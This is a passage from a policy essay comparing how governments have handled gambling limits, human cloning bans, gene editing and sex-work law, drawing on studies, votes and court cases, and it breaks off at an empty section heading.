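Norsk Tipping also limits each customer's total losses across all its games. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, a study of its account records, gives the limit as 20,000 kroner a month, about €1,700, and a tenth of that for customers aged 18 to 20. Many people could ruin themselves by losing much less than 20,000 kroner a month. Heavy gamblers may also reach the limit and go elsewhere. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that very few of the 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers surveyed said they did this, although anyone who had already left for a foreign site would have been unlikely to take part.

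Smaller restrictions on machines have had mixed results. When South Australia reduced the number allowed in each venue, gambling revenue rose, according to the review *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*. Perhaps the remaining machines were idle less often. The same review reports that Norway's ban on banknotes reduced gambling among teenagers, with the largest drop among those who gambled most. *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines* concludes that larger cuts work better and that removing machines entirely works best.

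### Britain's betting terminals and India's online ban

Britain kept its most controversial gambling machines legal but limited how fast people could lose money on them. Gamblers could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds on roulette at fixed-odds betting terminals in bookmakers' shops. Derek Webb, who made his fortune inventing the casino game Three Card Poker, paid for much of the campaign to reduce the maximum stake to £2. Amusement arcade owners, who competed with the bookmakers, helped to fund a group of MPs who also wanted the cut, so this was another coalition of bootleggers and Baptists. The government agreed to the cut in 2018 but planned to delay it until October 2019. After the sports minister, Tracey Crouch, resigned in protest, it brought the date forward to April 2019. William Hill, one of the largest bookmakers, soon announced plans to close about 700 shops.

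The British limit applied to the machine, not the gambler, so someone who had been staking £100 a spin in a shop could go home and play roulette on a phone, where the law set no maximum stake. Britain did not limit stakes on online slot games until 2025. Norway's loss limit avoids this problem, at least among Norsk Tipping's own games, because it covers each customer's losses across games.

In August 2025 India's parliament banned online games played for money, whether they depend on luck or skill, within days of seeing the bill. The law forbids companies to offer or advertise the games and forbids banks to process the payments. It punishes operators but not players. The government went ahead despite warnings from industry groups that it would lose more than 200 billion rupees a year in tax, so a government can decide to give up gambling revenue. Dream11, a fantasy cricket company that sponsored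 the national team, quickly stopped its paid contests. Companies challenged the law in several high courts, partly on the ground that Indian courts had long treated games of skill as legitimate business. The Supreme Court took over those cases in September 2025.

### "Responsible gambling" and the industry's money

Many places with a legal gambling industry rely on a milder approach called "responsible gambling". Its best-known statement is the Reno model, which the psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer published in 2004. Under the model, individuals decide for themselves whether to gamble and need good information to do so. Operators, governments and health services should work together to provide that information and to reduce harm, especially among the minority of people who get into trouble.

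In practice this has mostly meant optional tools for gamblers. DraftKings, one of the largest American betting companies, gives customers a summary of their spending, and trade groups promote deposit limits. Shatley told Fortune that these tools are meant for all customers, but people underuse or ignore them because they assume the tools are for those with a gambling problem.

Another common tool is self-exclusion, in which people ask gambling companies to turn them away. *Self-exclusion from gambling*, a comparison of seven places, found that these schemes tend to be weak and little used where governments care more about revenue than about limiting harm. Norway and Sweden enforce theirs better, partly because gamblers there have to identify themselves electronically. Delfabbro and King, whose literature review is summarised in the German study of deposit limits, suggest that compulsory limits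 may be the only kind that works, but they also worry that heavy gamblers will move to less regulated sites.

In 2017 Linda Hancock and Garry Smith argued that regulators had relied on the Reno model when they should have been protecting consumers. They thought the model suited the industry because it placed the problem in the gambler and drew attention away from the product. Other critics pointed to how the research was funded. Shaffer's research group, for example, had received funding from the National Center for Responsible Gaming, which American casino companies set up in 1996.

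The researchers who developed the model replied that their critics had misrepresented it, since it gives duties to operators and governments as well as gamblers. In 2019 they and a colleague compared industry-funded studies of responsible gambling with studies the industry had not funded, and reported no significant difference in the results.

That comparison addresses only part of the charge, because funding can also influence which questions researchers ask. Even if studies of warning messages are honest, nobody learns much about maximum stakes when most researchers study warning messages. The review of responsible product design found only four studies of legal restrictions on machines, two on their number and two on their features. One would expect such a gap if industry money had influenced the choice of topics, but the gap doesn't prove that it did.

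Gambling companies make much of their money from the people whom responsible gambling programmes are supposed to protect. They can sincerely support a helpline or a spending summary, but a measure that cut those people's losses would also cut the companies' revenue. Governments that depend on gambling taxes have the same conflict of interest, though to a lesser extent. Needle exchange never faced this problem, because no legal industry profited from shared needles.

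Gambling is so common that even a small risk can harm many people. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) cites an estimate that 46.2% of the world's adults gambled in the previous year. In 2024 a *Lancet Public Health* commission estimated that about 80 million adults had a gambling disorder or problematic gambling. It urged governments to treat gambling as a public health issue, as they do alcohol and tobacco, and to stop relying on individuals to protect themselves.

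The commission wanted tight limits on advertising and availability, compulsory registration of players and compulsory limits on their spending, but it did not ask every country to ban gambling. It also wanted governments to keep the industry from influencing policy or setting the research agenda. Norway already does much of this, but its government owns the company that loses revenue as a result. An American state would have to impose the same limits on private companies, which would have strong reason to fight them.

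## Human cloning: a ban almost everyone wanted and the dispute over its scope

Human cloning had no customers and brought in no revenue when lawmakers took it up in 1997, unlike gambling, which millions of people enjoyed and governments wanted to tax. In the early 2000s, surveys found that about 90% of Americans supported a ban on cloning babies, but Congress never passed one, and the United Nations never agreed on a treaty. Both camps wanted to forbid the birth of cloned children. The abolitionists also wanted to forbid cloning embryos for research, while their opponents wanted to allow that research under rules.

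### One procedure with two uses

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. *Human Cloning* (Johnson and Williams, 2006), a briefing for Congress, explains the method, called nuclear transfer. The Roslin team took the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, out of a sheep's egg. In its place they put the nucleus of an udder cell that came from a grown ewe. The egg developed into an embryo as if fertilised by a sperm, and the team placed the embryo in the womb of another sheep. They got one lamb from 277 attempts.

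Reproductive and research cloning in humans begin with the same steps, which, if they succeed, produce an embryo of about a hundred cells after about five days. In reproductive cloning, the embryo is placed in a woman's womb to start a pregnancy. In research cloning, it is kept in the laboratory, usually to extract stem cells, which can develop into most types of cell in the body. Extracting them destroys the embryo. Scientists hoped to use stem cells made with a patient's own DNA to grow tissue that the patient's immune system would not reject, for diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's.

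This overlap gave the abolitionists their best practical argument. Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas and Representative Dave Weldon of Florida, the Republicans who sponsored the main total ban in Congress, wrote in their bill that it would be "nearly impossible" to stop attempts at reproductive cloning once laboratories had cloned embryos. According to BioCentury's *Broad anti-cloning bill introduced*, they reasoned that moving an embryo into a womb is a simple procedure that would happen in the privacy of a doctor's clinic.

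Most abolitionists also had a moral objection. If human life begins with the embryo, research cloning creates a human being in order to destroy it, and the distinction between the two kinds of cloning matters very little. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) reports that some governments also thought banning only cloned births would imply approval of research cloning. Opponents of a total ban saw it as a threat to treatments that might save patients.

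### Deadlock in Congress

Congress first tried to pass a law in early 1998, after a Chicago physicist named Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human being. Republican senators introduced a total ban, and Democrats introduced a narrower one that covered only the birth of cloned children. The Republicans needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and lost 42 to 54. Senator Edward Kennedy, a sponsor of the narrower bill, said there was no hurry because "no reputable scientist wants to clone human beings". Nobody tried to pass his bill after that. The biotechnology industry had officially supported it, but according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*, the industry lobbied hard against the total ban and then did nothing to get the narrower one passed.

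Around the start of 2001, two teams of scientists said they would try to clone a baby. *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don't lock it just yet* reports that in July the House of Representatives voted 249 to 178 against an amendment to allow research cloning. The House then passed Weldon's bill to ban all human cloning by 265 to 162. Offenders would have faced up to ten years in prison, and President George W. Bush was ready to sign the bill.

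The Senate was much more evenly split. In 2002, 40 to 45 senators supported Brownback's total ban and about as many opposed it. Most of the opponents preferred a bill by Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein that banned cloning to produce children but allowed it for research. The majority leader, Tom Daschle, who also favoured the research, offered to hold a vote on Brownback's bill and then on the other, but Brownback refused. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* explains that he feared his own supporters would vote for the narrower bill if his failed, to get some restriction on cloning passed.

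He was probably right to worry. Suppose 45 senators want a total ban, 45 want a ban on births only, and ten are undecided. If the total ban fails first, only six of its supporters need to switch to the narrower bill to give it a majority. Brownback offered to accept Daschle's voting order if he could propose amendments to the Kennedy-Feinstein bill, but Daschle refused and moved on to other business.

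In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, which Bush had set up, offered a possible compromise. It unanimously opposed cloning babies and voted 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning. Two of the ten had no ethical objection to the research but wanted more time for debate. Brownback looked for support for a moratorium, and senators on the other side considered tighter controls on research, but neither proposal attracted enough votes. The House passed a total ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, but the Senate again did not vote on it, and no federal statute followed.

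The Center for Genetics and Society, which wanted a moratorium itself, blames the deadlock on abortion politics and the biotechnology lobby. Abortion explains why so few senators would cross over. The industry, for its part, was comfortable with the deadlock. The Center for Public Integrity's *Lobbying, old-time politics block legislation on human cloning* reports that the industry opposed human cloning but did not favour any legislation, because it feared limits on research. Johnson and Williams add that the industry thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could already regulate cloning. Some legal scholars doubted this, since the FDA's claim to authority depended on treating a cloned embryo as a kind of drug.

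Without a federal law, scientists could legally clone embryos for research with private money in most states. But the abolitionists kept the condition that Congress had attached to each year's health budget since 1996, which barred federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, including by cloning. By April 2006, 13 states had banned reproductive cloning, and six of these had also banned research cloning, while California and New Jersey expressly allowed it.

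### Feminists and the religious right

Some people on the left also wanted a total ban. Judy Norsigian, co-author of the feminist health guide *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, and the biologist Stuart Newman testified in favour of the 2001 House bill. Norsigian and Newman (2001) acknowledged in *Ban Human Cloning Right Now* that this put them on the same side as conservatives who opposed abortion. Bernie Sanders, a socialist, voted for the ban along with Tom DeLay, one of the most conservative Republicans in the House.

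Norsigian worried mainly about the supply of eggs. Women's eNews' *Cloning Debate Splits Women's Health Movement* (2002) explains that researchers would need many eggs, and that doctors would have to give women drugs to produce about a dozen in a month instead of one. She feared that poor women would take the risk for the money. Other critics on the left feared that companies would move from cloning to designing and selling children with desirable traits. Phyllis Greenberger, president of the Society for Women's Health Research, thought the argument about eggs was paternalistic and asked, "Do we not have minds of our own?"

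The worry about eggs proved reasonable. In 2004 and 2005 a South Korean team under Hwang Woo Suk announced that it had extracted stem cells from cloned human embryos. Junior scientists on the team had secretly given their own eggs, and the team had paid them and other women. Hwang's university later found that he had fabricated the results.

In early 2002 the activist Jeremy Rifkin collected 68 signatures, mostly from people on the left, for a statement supporting a ban on all cloning. The alliance then began to break up. *Sins of Petition*, an article in The American Prospect, a liberal magazine hostile to the statement, describes signers who backed away once they saw what they had endorsed. The historian Howard Zinn asked the reporter to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then admitted, "I didn't really know the issues." Meanwhile, the National Right to Life Committee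 pressured two Democratic senators with advertisements boasting of support from environmental and women's groups.

Norsigian and others moved to a second letter, which called for a ban on cloning to produce children and a moratorium on cloning for research. This did not satisfy some signers. Herbert Gans, a sociologist, withdrew because he thought anti-abortion groups had changed the political meaning of the petition. Michael Walzer, editor of the magazine *Dissent*, said the letter "seemed to bring us too close to Senator Brownback's position".

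The feminists and conservatives agreed on the vote but had different goals. Norsigian supported stem-cell research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, which most of her conservative allies opposed. The large abortion-rights organisations stayed neutral, while some women's health experts warned that a law protecting embryos from the moment of conception would set a dangerous precedent. Yandle's bootleggers can support a Sunday closing law without caring whether the Baptists win the moral argument. Here both partners cared, so feminists had reason to fear a victory on conservative terms. A partner with a financial interest might have made the coalition more stable, but the companies with money at stake opposed the total ban.

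The left's support probably made little difference in the House. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* counts 21 members who voted for the ban despite mostly supporting abortion rights. If all 21 had voted no, the ban would still have passed by 244 to 183. Brownback's Senate bill needed Democrats far more, but only one, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, publicly supported it.

### The treaty that became a declaration

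France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*, they left out research cloning because they did not think countries could agree on it. They wanted a quick treaty on the point nobody disputed, and that treaty might later serve as a model for others.

Costa Rica, the United States and dozens of other countries responded by proposing a total ban, which The Washington Times (2003) noted would have been stricter than American law. Belgium led a group that kept to the original idea. Its draft would have required every country to ban reproductive cloning and to control other forms through a ban, a moratorium or legislation. A country could therefore have signed the Belgian treaty and still outlawed research cloning at home. But the Americans wanted to stop the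 research everywhere, and The Scientist's *UN delays cloning vote* reports that their delegate called a partial ban "unacceptable" in 2004.

In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, asked the UN's legal committee to put off the question for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists how each country voted. France and Germany, which had asked for the treaty, voted to postpone it, as did Britain, Belgium, China and Japan. The United States, Spain and Costa Rica voted against. Supporters of the narrower treaty seem to have feared losing to the total ban and preferred no vote. Brownback, who supported a total ban, had made much the same choice a year earlier.

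The General Assembly shortened the delay to a year, but by late 2004 the countries had given up on a treaty, and Italy proposed a nonbinding declaration instead. The committee approved it in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it on March 8 by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asks countries to ban human cloning in all its forms, "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that thinks research cloning is compatible with both can read this as asking only for a ban on cloning to produce children.

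A country's vote did not reliably reflect its own laws, as the table shows. The table draws partly on the delegates' explanations in the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

| Country | Cloning for birth, 2005 | Cloning for research, 2005 | Vote on the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Banned | Allowed under licence | Against |
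| Japan | Banned | Allowed under strict conditions | Against |
| Canada | Banned | Banned | Against |
| Norway | Banned | Banned | Against |
| Germany | Banned | Banned | For |
| United States | No federal ban | No federal ban, but no federal money | For |

Norway's delegate saw no merit in a non-binding declaration. Germany's delegate voted for it but noted that fewer than half the UN's members had supported it. Britain's delegate said it would not affect research in Britain. The campaigners for a total ban had won a majority of the votes, but they had not stopped any of the research they objected to. They had also helped to prevent a treaty banning reproductive cloning, which every country said it wanted.

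UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, tried again in 2008. A working group of its bioethics committee first recommended a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, then only more international discussion, then a treaty again. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, reports that government delegates saw no sign that countries had changed their positions. The committee's outgoing chair concluded in 2011 that agreement would never be possible, because the underlying dispute was about the status of the early embryo. By 2015 the delegates were more favourable to a ban, but there was still no practical progress.

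### Britain's law

Britain settled the question in 2001. In January Parliament widened the purposes for which scientists could get a licence to study embryos, which opened the way to research cloning. In November a court ruled that the existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones. Parliament quickly passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any method other than fertilisation. In 2004 the regulator licensed a team in Newcastle to clone embryos for research, and in May 2005 the team announced that it had cloned one.

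Britain had the advantage of an existing regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licensed both fertility clinics and embryo research. Brownback and Weldon argued that officials could never police what happened to cloned embryos once they existed, but a regulator that inspects every laboratory holding human embryos has some chance of doing so. The United States had no such body for private laboratories and clinics, so Brownback and Weldon's argument was stronger there. Britain could also act without first settling the status of the embryo, because its Parliament could decide by majority vote. A bill in the US Senate usually needs 60 votes out of 100, and a UN treaty needs near-consensus to be useful.

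### Why there has been no confirmed cloned child

Several people have claimed to have cloned a baby or to have tried. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It never produced the genetic tests it had promised. In January 2004 the fertility specialist Panos Zavos said he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. Two weeks later he reported that the pregnancy had failed. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child, and some pause advocates cite this as a precedent for restraint over AI.

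The law can't be the main reason, because the United States had no federal ban and many poorer countries had no rules at all. A determined group could have found somewhere to work, and Clonaid said Eve was born outside the United States. But the threat of legal trouble had some effect. FDA officials investigated a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia in 2001, and it closed shortly afterwards.

The risks were a much greater obstacle. Cloning other mammals rarely succeeds and often produces abnormal offspring. If cloning a human took as many attempts as Dolly did, and each donor supplied a dozen eggs, one baby would require eggs from about 23 women. Some of the pregnancies would probably end in miscarriage or a severely ill child. In January 2002 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged the procedure too dangerous to use in people and recommended a legal ban,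 to be reconsidered in five years if there was convincing new evidence on safety.

Scientists' refusal to take part also mattered. A rogue doctor needs skilled embryologists, and most of them would have ruined their careers by helping. Even research cloning was hard to arrange. A Harvard group spent more than two and a half years getting approval from eight boards and committees at five institutions, and the conditions included a ban on reproductive cloning. But Langlois notes that people on both sides of the ethical debate mostly agreed that attempting reproductive cloning would be wrong for now because of the health risks, so it is unclear how many scientists would still refuse if it were safe.

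There was also little demand for cloning, because infertile couples could use ordinary fertility treatment or donated eggs and sperm, and few people wanted a genetic copy of themselves. Still, the Center for Public Integrity describes one early cloning project that had fifty women willing to carry cloned embryos and a wealthy couple who hoped to clone their dead daughter. Weak demand explains why cloning never became a business, but it would not have prevented a single birth, which needs only one rich client.

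Then scientists found a substitute for research cloning. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes, and in 2007 his team and another in Wisconsin did it with human cells. The method needs no eggs and destroys no embryos. Ian Wilmut, who had led the Dolly team, gave up his plans to clone human embryos and turned to the new method. It removed much of the reason to improve human nuclear transfer, which made it less likely that researchers would learn how to clone a baby as a by-product. But the method came ten years after Dolly, so it cannot explain why no cloned babies were born before then.

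Researchers later overcame some of the technical obstacles. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon extracted stem cells from cloned human embryos, as Hwang had falsely claimed to have done. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the birth of two cloned monkeys, the first primates cloned by Dolly's method. The team had used cells from a fetus and placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. When it used cells from an adult, the newborns soon died. After 2013 a rogue clinic could in principle have used a published method to make a cloned human embryo, but no birth has been confirmed. The most likely reasons seem to be the danger and the lack of demand, while the law and professionals' refusal to help made it harder for the few who still wanted to try.

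### Gene-edited babies

Genome editing gives a rough idea of what might have happened if cloning had been easier. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Editing DNA in a way that children can inherit broke Chinese rules, and most scientists in the field thought it was far too early to try. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

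He needed only to inject the editing tools into embryos from ordinary fertility treatment, which usually has a reasonable chance of leading to a birth. He also had a medical reason, though a weak one, and recruited couples in which the father had HIV. Both technologies faced rules and professional disapproval, which failed to stop editing at least once. This suggests that they would not have been enough to stop cloning if it had been as easy.

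The pressure to allow editing has since grown, although in May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. A year later researchers reported editing human embryos with base editing, a newer technique that changes single letters of DNA. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that it often works better than older methods. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* suggests that demand could come from patients whose genetic disease doctors have treated by editing, because they can still pass the mutation on to their children. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that is testing its technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh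 the risks.

Since 2015 Congress has blocked births from edited embryos through a condition in the FDA's annual budget, which stops the agency from considering any application to start a pregnancy with such an embryo. Privately funded laboratories can still edit embryos for research. This is close to the cloning law that Kennedy and Feinstein wanted, and Congress did this without a separate vote on the status of the embryo. But as with the ban on federal money for needle exchange, the condition lapses unless Congress regularly renews it.

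The ethical case for a ban is also disputed. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan challenge the prohibition on heritable editing because scientists may soon be able to reverse the edits. Caplan was one of the experts who briefed the UN's cloning committee in 2002. Reliable reversal would considerably weaken the common objection that a mistake would pass down through generations. The agreement against cloning babies is open to a similar challenge, because much of it depends on how often cloning still goes wrong.

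## Sex work: punishing buyers or removing criminal penalties

Some of the feminists who opposed cloning feared winning on their conservative allies' terms. That had already happened to Josephine Butler's campaign in Victorian Britain. Butler set out to stop the state from controlling prostitutes and succeeded, but many of her supporters then demanded tougher policing of the same women.

### Butler's campaign and the people who took it over

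Parliament passed the first Contagious Diseases Act in 1864 because venereal disease was putting so many soldiers and sailors in hospital, and extended it in 1866 and 1869. In certain garrison towns and ports, plain-clothes police could identify a woman as a "common prostitute" and make her undergo regular internal examinations, but the men were not examined. Doctors who found an infection could hold her in hospital for months, and a woman who refused the examination could go to prison.

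The Acts assumed that men would keep buying sex and tried to make it safer, so in one sense they were harm reduction. But unlike a needle exchange, which protects the people who choose to use it, they protected the customers by coercing the women.

From 1869 Butler, a clergyman's wife, led the Ladies' National Association against the Acts. The campaign drew feminists who objected that the law punished only women for what men also did, working-class radicals who resented police power over their wives and daughters, and many Nonconformist Christians who thought the state was licensing sin. In 1870 the campaigners helped defeat Sir Henry Storks, a supporter of the Acts, at a by-election in Colchester, a tactic that the Anti-Saloon League later made routine. Parliament suspended the compulsory examinations in 1883 and repealed the Acts in 1886. The campaigners called their cause abolition, meaning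 the abolition of state regulation.

In 1885 the journalist W. T. Stead, with Butler's help, published sensational articles about the sale of young girls in London. Parliament responded by raising the age of consent from 13 to 16 and giving the police stronger powers against brothels. That summer reformers founded the National Vigilance Association, which drew in many people from the repeal campaign and pressed for prosecutions under the new law. The historian Judith Walkowitz argues that the crackdown made prostitutes more dependent on pimps, because they could no longer safely share a lodging house. Butler later warned her followers against people who thought they could make others moral by force.

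The coalition had agreed on which law to repeal but not on what should follow. Repealing the Acts satisfied the radicals but not the moral campaigners, because prostitution continued. The campaigners inherited an organised movement and an angry public. Butler also hoped prostitution would end, but through persuasion. Her allies largely kept that aim but changed the methods, and the methods mattered more than the aim to women whose lodging houses the police raided.

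Later abolitionists brought their cause into international law through a 1949 United Nations convention, which describes prostitution as incompatible with human dignity and requires countries to punish those who exploit it.

### Three positions and their laws

Modern abolitionist feminists, and many former prostitutes who call themselves survivors, see prostitution as a form of male violence. They argue that poverty or earlier abuse has already compromised the consent that money buys. Several such groups told the European Court of Human Rights about an Australian study in which 75% of prostitutes had suffered sexual violence before age 16. *Unbuyable Debate*, by the feminist organisation FiLiA, calls prostitution "effectively rape for money". These campaigners want the law to punish the buyer, treat the seller as a victim and pay for her to leave.

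Sex workers' organisations hold that adults can consent to sell sex and that criminal law makes the work dangerous, even when it targets only the buyer. They want to decriminalise selling, buying and managing, while keeping the laws against rape, coercion and the involvement of children. Amnesty International and many public health researchers agree with them. The camps also differ over whether to say "sex work", which implies a job, or "prostitution", which many sex workers think implies a vice.

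Supporters of licensing think sex work will continue whatever the law is, and they want it in known places under known rules. Many sex workers' groups dislike licensing too, because people who cannot or will not register stay outside the law. Licensing often includes compulsory health checks, which makes it the closest modern system to the one Butler fought.

| Place | Selling sex | Buying sex | Running a brothel |
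|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Legal | Crime | Crime |
| New Zealand | Legal, except for people on temporary visas | Legal | Legal with a certificate |
| Germany | Legal with registration | Legal | Legal with a permit |
| Scotland | Legal, but soliciting in public is a crime | Legal, but soliciting in public is a crime | Crime |
| Most of the United States | Crime | Crime | Crime |

### Sweden's ban on buying sex

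Sweden's law took effect in January 1999 as part of a wider package on men's violence against women. It aimed to shrink the trade by reducing demand, without punishing the women in it. Sellers still faced some legal trouble because Sweden kept its laws against procuring, which cover people who help or profit from someone else's prostitution. Landlords who knowingly let flats to sex workers risked prosecution, so the workers risked eviction.

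In 2010 a Swedish government inquiry led by Anna Skarhed, the Chancellor of Justice, reported that street prostitution in Sweden had halved since 1999. It estimated that in 2008 Norway and Denmark, which had no ban at the time, each had about three times as much street prostitution as Sweden. It found no sign that the women had moved indoors.

Critics, notably the researchers Susanne Dodillet and Petra Östergren, replied that the inquiry could not know this. Mobile phones and the internet had moved much of the trade off the street in many countries, so fewer women on the street might not mean a smaller trade overall. The government had also told the inquiry to assume that the ban would stay. Some people who still sold sex told the inquiry that the law had made them feel more stigmatised, which the inquiry treated as consistent with the law's purpose. The inquiry was therefore a fairly good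 source on the street trade but a poor one on what happened to people who kept selling sex.

Sweden's ban on buying sex has done very well politically. Norway and Iceland passed similar laws in 2009, followed by Northern Ireland, France and Ireland. 404 Media's *Sweden Expands Anti-Sex Work Law to Criminalize Paying for Custom OnlyFans Clips* adds Maine to the list. Supporters of the French law told the European Court of Human Rights that up to 75% of Swedes had opposed the ban when it passed, and that 70% later backed it. Supporters of Prohibition in the United States had also expected public opinion to follow the law, but it lost public support within fourteen years. Sweden's ban required much less change from most people, since few had ever paid for sex.

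### New Zealand's one-vote majority

New Zealand took the opposite course in 2003. Selling sex was already legal, but soliciting and brothel-keeping were crimes, and the police could use a stock of condoms as evidence. Sex workers had founded the New Zealand Prostitutes' Collective in 1987, and it soon received government money for HIV prevention. The Collective campaigned for reform with women's and public health groups. Parliament passed the Prostitution Reform Act by 60 votes to 59, with one abstention. If the member who abstained had voted no, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed.

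The Act put brothels under ordinary employment and safety rules and gave sex workers the right to refuse any client at any time. Up to four people could work together without a certificate, whereas under the Nordic model colleagues who share a flat for safety can be breaking brothel laws. To prevent trafficking, Parliament also barred people on temporary visas from sex work, which left some migrants still working illegally.

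The Act required an official review, and in 2008 the review committee concluded that most sex workers were better off and that the trade had not grown, though opponents had predicted a boom. The committee relied heavily on a survey of 772 sex workers by the Christchurch School of Medicine, in which more than 60% said they felt more able to refuse a client than before. Most also thought the law could do little about violence, and few reported attacks to the police. The survey depended on people's memories of conditions before 2003, and the collective that had campaigned for the law helped find the participants.

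Neither country has reversed its law. New Zealand's has lasted 23 years and Sweden's almost 28, much longer than drug decriminalisation lasted in Oregon or British Columbia. New Zealand's reformers promised sex workers better conditions and more protection, which the law could largely provide on its own, whereas supporters of the drug reforms led people to expect fewer deaths.

### Counting a hidden trade

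New Zealand's review committee first estimated that the country had about 5,900 sex workers and later about 2,300. It attributed the gap to its methods rather than to a real fall of that size. In Germany, an estimate of 400,000 has circulated since the 1980s, but only around 30,000 people were registered after registration became compulsory in 2017.

Sex workers are hard to count because they have good reasons to hide their work from landlords, tax offices, immigration officials and their own families. Many work part-time or move between cities. One person may post several advertisements, while someone who relies on regular clients posts none. Researchers usually find participants through clinics and outreach services, which know the street trade better than other kinds of sex work.

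Trafficking is even harder to count, because it is a crime within a hidden trade and countries define it differently. Police who look harder will find more of it. French supporters of the purchase ban cited a 54% rise in proceedings against procurers as a success, but the rise could also mean there was more procuring. A study for the Dutch parliament compared the effects of eight countries' prostitution laws on trafficking and reached no conclusion because the data were too poor.

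*Does legalized prostitution increase human trafficking?* (Cho, Dreher and Neumayer, 2013) is the best-known attempt to measure how legalisation affects trafficking. Legalisation could increase trafficking by enlarging the market (the scale effect) or reduce it by leading buyers to prefer legal sellers (the substitution effect). In a country with 1,000 sex workers, 10% of them trafficked, legalisation that raised the total to 1,600 and cut the trafficked share to 8% would increase the number of victims from 100 to 128.

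Cho and colleagues compared up to 150 countries and found that the scale effect was larger, and that countries with legal prostitution reported more trafficking into them. Washington Monthly notes that closer studies of Sweden, Denmark and Germany, which changed their laws, had similar results. But the comparison relied on reported trafficking, and a country with legal brothels, an active press and well-funded police may report more of the trafficking that occurs. It also covered only a single point in time, so it cannot separate the effect of the law from other differences between countries. The scale effect is plausible, since Rhode Island's indoor market also grew when it became legal, but the size of the effect on trafficking is unknown.

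### Two claims about rape

In 2003 a Rhode Island judge unexpectedly decriminalised indoor prostitution, and the state made it a crime again in 2009. Cunningham and Shah (2014), in *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution*, used a synthetic control, the method researchers later applied to Oregon's drug law. They found 824 (31%) fewer reported rapes than expected from 2004 to 2009, and 1,035 (39%) fewer cases of gonorrhoea among women. The falls were 30% and over 40% in the published version (Cunningham and Shah, 2018).

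Lachapelle, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Decriminalization of Prostitution Reduce Rape and Sexually Transmitted Disease?*, argued that the earlier study had the wrong starting date, because indoor prostitution had been legal since the legislature amended the criminal code in 1980. They also argued that the rape rate in 2003 was unusually high. Rhode Island had 36.9 reported rapes per 100,000 people in 2002, 49.9 in 2003 and 29.9 in 2004. The 2004 rate is 40% lower than the 2003 rate but only 19% lower than the 2002 rate.

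These objections weaken the study but do not refute it. The indoor market grew after the ruling, which suggests that the ruling changed something in practice, whatever the code had meant since 1980. Lachapelle and colleagues plotted the official figures but did not rerun the study's statistical models, which use data from several earlier years and so depend less on 2003 than a simple before-and-after comparison would. Still, the finding comes from one small state with erratic figures.

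Donna Hughes, one of these critics, sits on the board of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against the sex trade. But in Reason's *No, Rhode Island Didn't 'Accidentally' Decriminalize Prostitution*, a supporter of decriminalisation also criticised the study, calling it "deeply flawed", and felt obliged to tell others not to promote it.

A second study, since retracted, seemed to show the reverse of the Rhode Island result. In 2024 the economist Riccardo Ciacci claimed that Sweden's ban on buying sex had increased reported rapes by as much as 62%. Three other economists doubted this, partly because reported rapes had been stable around 1999. According to Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* (2026), a committee the journal appointed found a fundamental statistical error but no misconduct. The journal published Ciacci's reanalysis in 2025 and retracted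 the original paper that June.

In *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape*, Adema, Folke and Rickne (2026) re-examined both of Ciacci's papers and found that the reported increase in rape vanished when they ran the analysis as the papers described it. They did not show that the ban had no effect on rape. Ciacci still defends the conclusion and says that a result can fail to be robust without being wrong. Adema told Retraction Watch that such reforms are notoriously hard to study, because a law that starts everywhere in a country on the same day leaves no comparison group.

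### What the health research covers

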